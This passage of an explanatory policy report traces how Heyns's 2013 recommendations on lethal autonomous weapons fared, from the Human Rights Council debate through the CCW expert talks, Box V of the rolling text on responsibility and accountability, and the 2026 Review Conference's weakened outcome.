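Much of the debate was about which forum should discuss the subject next. The United States said the subject went beyond the Council's core expertise and asked for a forum that focused on the law of war and included the states that had such weapons or were considering them. The European Union preferred the UN's arms control bodies. France suggested the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose parties decide by consensus. Brazil also suggested the CCW, but thought the Council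 should continue to examine the subject from its own perspective.

There was a good case for moving the discussion to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), since arms control meetings include military and technical experts. But the CCW deals with weapons in war, which left out the use of these weapons by police, something Heyns had also worried about.

Several delegates discussed blame. Sierra Leone's was the most direct, asking "who is to blame" when the use of such robots breaks the law of war. No other state chose among the parties Heyns had named as possibly responsible, although some of the replies suggest an answer.

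Switzerland said that states may never delegate their responsibility for the use of lethal force. This gave priority to state responsibility, which Heyns had discussed last. Mexico wanted legal accountability to cover how weapons are developed, acquired and transferred as well as how they are used, which would include the people who make and sell them. Morocco wanted to emphasize responsibility for deaths caused by a malfunction, which is the hardest case for criminal law.

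France said that its military and political leaders bear full responsibility when they decide to use armed force, and that people must keep their role in the decision to open fire. This was easier for France to say because, by its own account, it neither had nor intended to acquire robotic weapons able to fire independently. France explained who is responsible when humans decide, but Sierra Leone had asked who is responsible when they do not. The UN's disarmament office said that there must be adequate human accountability at all times, and asked how anyone could maintain it "when humans are no longer involved in the final decision".

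### What became of the recommendations

No state is known to have declared a moratorium of the kind Heyns described. France came closest, but it stated only its present policy and did not promise to wait for an international framework.

The Council did not call for moratoria either. Sweden, which traditionally drafts the Council's resolutions on unlawful killings, said during the debate that the next one, in 2014, would renew the Special Rapporteur's mandate and include paragraphs on "the substance of the issue". The campaign took this to mean that Sweden planned to act on Heyns's recommendations, but in the transcript "the issue" refers to unlawful killing in general. Resolution 26/12 of June 2014 extended the mandate but did not ask states for a moratorium.

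The High Commissioner never convened the panel. Brazil, Switzerland and Sierra Leone had supported it. France had questioned the need for it, and Austria had found the idea interesting but thought the Council was the wrong framework. In November 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed to take up the subject. This met Heyns's request for international debate, but it left the debate to governments and set no one-year deadline.

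States can still choose whether to disclose their weapons reviews. The United States publishes its directive, which meets Heyns's minimum of explaining the review procedure. But DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies that procedure. Without some account of actual reviews, outsiders cannot tell whether the requirement for senior approval ever stops a weapon.

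Heyns addressed his call for codes of conduct to developers. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and the 2023 directive applies them to weapons, but they bind the department that buys the weapons, not the developers. A company that writes its own code of conduct may also find it hard to enforce, because the White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier can disable or block an AI system on which American forces depend.

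Heyns's argument had more success in the UN Human Rights Committee, a body separate from the Council, whose 18 independent experts monitor the main treaty on civil and political rights. In General Comment No. 36 (2018), which interprets the right to life in article 6 of that treaty, the Committee wrote that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including about legal responsibility for their use. It concluded that states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use complies with article 6 and other relevant international law.

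This is close to the burden of proof that Heyns proposed in 2013, but it also covers development, which he left out of his moratorium. Heyns was a member of the Committee by 2018, which makes the agreement less striking. General comments carry weight as interpretations of the treaty, but they do not bind states as the treaty does. This one lists legal responsibility among the open questions and does not say whether a state must be able to name a responsible person before it uses the weapon.

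## How have the CCW talks dealt with responsibility since 2013?

In November 2013, less than six months after the Human Rights Council debated Heyns's report, the parties to the CCW took up autonomous weapons, which they call lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they told their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts to discuss questions about the technology "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention". The experts met in May 2014 under the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, and again in 2015 and 2016. Heyns spoke about human rights law at the first two meetings. At the end of 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which states discuss the weapons themselves.

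Heyns had written about the right to life, in policing as well as in war, but when the debate moved to the CCW, delegates mainly asked whether armies could use autonomous weapons in line with IHL. They came to treat responsibility as a result of human control, reasoning that people can answer for what a weapon does if they keep control of it. Campaigners reason in the same way. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that "meaningful responsibility and accountability" are possible only with meaningful human control, much as Heyns did in 2017. This is a good reason to insist on control, but it does not establish who is responsible when control fails.

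The role of human rights law shrank further at the end of the talks. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the GGE on 1 September 2026, welcomed a draft reference to "applicable international law, in particular IHL", because the wider phrase left room for human rights law. Days later the GGE narrowed the scope to IHL alone, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The GGE's chair described one of the agreed requirements a little more broadly, as compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. Neither description covers the police use that worried Heyns.

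### The guiding principles of 2019

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which became the basis of their later work, according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. Two concern responsibility. Under one, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this throughout a weapon's life cycle. The other calls for accountability for "developing, deploying and using" any emerging weapon, in accordance with international law and within a responsible chain of human command and control.

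The statement about machines settled very little, because Heyns had already ruled out holding the machine responsible and his difficulty was choosing among the people. The principle on accountability went further, because the word "developing" extends it to those who design and build a weapon. But it did not specify who should answer for a killing, or what should happen if no one was at fault.

### Box V of the rolling text

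Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, got states to argue about wording. In 2024 he proposed a "rolling text", a draft of elements for a possible instrument, which he kept revising during the talks. It had five parts, called boxes. Box V is about "Responsibility & Accountability", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (2025), and has five paragraphs in the version of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025).

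Paragraph 1 builds on the 2019 principle. States, parties to armed conflict and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions with regard to LAWS", because they cannot transfer responsibility to machines. Including parties to armed conflict covers armed groups, for which Heyns had seen that state responsibility would not help. The word "decisions" is the weak point, because in the case of the man with the steel pipe, the officer decided to send the weapon on patrol but nobody decided to kill that man. Pakistan told the GGE in September 2026 that responsibility should also cover the consequences of decisions, which would deal with the problem more directly.

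Paragraph 2 provides that states "must" ensure individual accountability for the use of LAWS, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control. States have this duty only "in accordance with their obligations under IHL", so paragraph 2 does not oblige a state to convict anyone if nobody had the guilty mind that existing law requires.

Under paragraph 3, states should provide understandable interfaces, instructions for using the weapons, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. These measures are mostly meant to prevent mistakes, but they also affect blame. Heyns had doubted that commanders would understand the programming well enough to deserve punishment. An officer who was taught in training that the software tends to confuse pipes with launchers would find it hard to plead ignorance.

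Paragraph 4 directs states to prevent and suppress violations of international law relating to LAWS by anyone under their jurisdiction. It could apply to a programmer or a company, but only one that had taken part in a violation. Paragraph 5 requires "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of IHL, whereas Heyns had wanted a review after every lethal use. Under paragraph 5, the army would first judge whether the pipe incident might be a violation and then investigate itself, and it would not have to tell the family what it found.

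The table compares the December text with the people and remedies that Heyns discussed.

| In Heyns's report | In the rolling text of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Commanders and subordinates | Yes, as individuals within a responsible chain of command |
| Political leaders | Not by name |
| Programmers, manufacturers and sellers | Not by name, though responsibility extends across the weapon's life cycle |
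| The state | Yes, by name |
| Someone who accepts responsibility in advance | No |
| Recording devices | No |
| Review after every lethal use | Only investigation of possible IHL violations |
| New rules on command responsibility | No |
| Compensation for victims | No |

A measure in Box III might have done more for the man with the pipe than anything in Box V. It would have had states restrict LAWS to "military objects" within a defined perimeter, so an army that followed it strictly would not have sent a weapon into a town to look for fighters. But the measure was worded as something states "should" do, and in September Human Rights Watch was still calling for a prohibition on weapons that target people.

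### What the last session changed

States went through the draft for the last time between 31 August and 4 September 2026. In den Bosch had circulated it on 5 June and suggested further changes in August. Paragraphs 43 to 47 now contained what had been Box V, largely unchanged. The important addition for responsibility was in paragraph 40, which said weapons were to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The December version uses none of those words.

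In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, Pakistan explained why the four concepts mattered. Before an attack, someone has to judge that the weapon's effects will be lawful, which is possible only if its behaviour is predictable and consistent. After an attack, investigators can establish who was at fault only if they can trace and explain what the weapon did. Pakistan therefore called the four concepts the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability.

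Russia objected that the concepts were unclear and that nobody had explained how to apply them in practice. The complaint was reasonable, since the draft left the terms undefined. Russia offered to help define them, but the GGE eventually removed them. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text, which also lost its references to ethical considerations and to design and development. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the two countries also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

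Two of these cuts bear directly on Heyns's concerns. One removed traceability, the closest the drafts came to his proposal for recording devices. Without it, a state could honestly investigate the pipe killing and find that the weapon had kept no usable evidence. The other removed "design and development", continuing a shift in focus away from the people who make the weapons. The 2019 principles expressly covered accountability for development, whereas paragraph 2 of Box V dealt only with use.

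Russia also wanted to delete the paragraph on investigations, which it considered interference in states' internal affairs. In den Bosch had already limited the paragraph to a state's own use of the weapons. Pakistan replied that the word "internal" left each state free to design its own mechanism, and that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Human Rights Watch, which had asked for the accountability measures to stay, does not list this paragraph among the losses, which suggests that it survived.

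The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, In den Bosch said the agreed elements still included measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate regretted that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

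The report also contains a working description of LAWS, which states lacked in 2013. It depends on what a system can do rather than what its designers intended. This test is broad, but its breadth constrains armies much less than it would have under Heyns's moratorium, because the elements restrict how states use most LAWS and prohibit only those that cannot comply with the law.

### Does the law have a gap to fill?

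Both sides of the main dispute can accept the rolling text's statement that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines", but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Russia and the United States think people already have all the necessary duties. Others think new rules are needed because a machine can now make the choice those duties were meant to govern.

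At the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate said that international law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose its own form of it. The United States told the GGE that several paragraphs of the draft either misstated IHL or went beyond the scope of the CCW. The American delegate wanted to change a reference to civilians as "the object of an attack by LAWS" to read "by means of LAWS", because the weapons are not persons. This matches Schmitt's analysis, in which a person attacks and the weapon is only the means.

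Türkiye went furthest in limiting the elements' effect. Just before the GGE adopted them, its delegate said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the elements create no new obligations and that "must" refers only to duties a state already has. The delegate added that references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL.

More than 100 states have pushed for new law because they believe the weapons raise entirely new challenges, according to Guardian reporting in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Austria has argued that without common rules, states will develop "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which could undermine the law they claim to follow.

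Existing law already binds everyone who sends an autonomous weapon into battle, as its defenders say, but nobody can be convicted under it when several careful people each make an excusable error. A treaty based on the December version of Box V would not change that, since the text contains no new offence and no compensation scheme. It would instead help when a court has to decide what a commander should have known, because common rules on testing, training and control would give the court a standard to judge the commander by. For that purpose, Austria's argument is stronger than the general claim that the law has a gap.

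### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The UN General Assembly, in resolution 80/57, had already called on the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members, but any one member can block a decision.

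Løvold (2026) recounts the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 still won the support of a clear majority, and about a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. Over the next few days, the proposal's supporters gave up one term after another. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. the text contained neither.

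The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. The group of experts is to report back in 2028, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, which draws on reporting by Politico and NPR. The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

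Løvold calls the result a non-committal process, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, called it "an empty agreement". That is a little too harsh, because states have now at least agreed to work on the instrument itself, while the previous mandate was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). But Russia and the United States can each still prevent the instrument from becoming binding, and the states that want clauses on traceability or development will have to persuade the governments that removed these clauses to restore them.

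### How much of this goes back to Heyns?

France suggested the CCW as the forum during the debate on the 2013 report, which is the clearest link between the report and the talks. Heyns then put the human rights case to the experts in person. So the report probably helped to start the talks, or at least brought them forward, though campaigners were pressing governments at the same time.

The report's influence on the wording about responsibility is much harder to find. The December 2025 text does not cite Heyns or reproduce his list of people who might answer for a killing. He was not the only one to say that a machine cannot be accountable, or the first to ask who would be responsible. Paragraph 3 of Box V seems closest to American policy. The Pentagon's 2012 directive also set out to reduce "unintended engagements" through understandable interfaces, doctrine and training.

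The December text contains none of Heyns's most recognisable proposals, which were recording devices, a review after every lethal use and responsibility assigned in advance. His approach has lasted better in the UN's human rights bodies. Volker Türk holds the office that Heyns wanted to convene his panel of experts. On 13 November 2026, three days before the Review Conference opened, Türk urged states to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons and "protect human lives", as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*.
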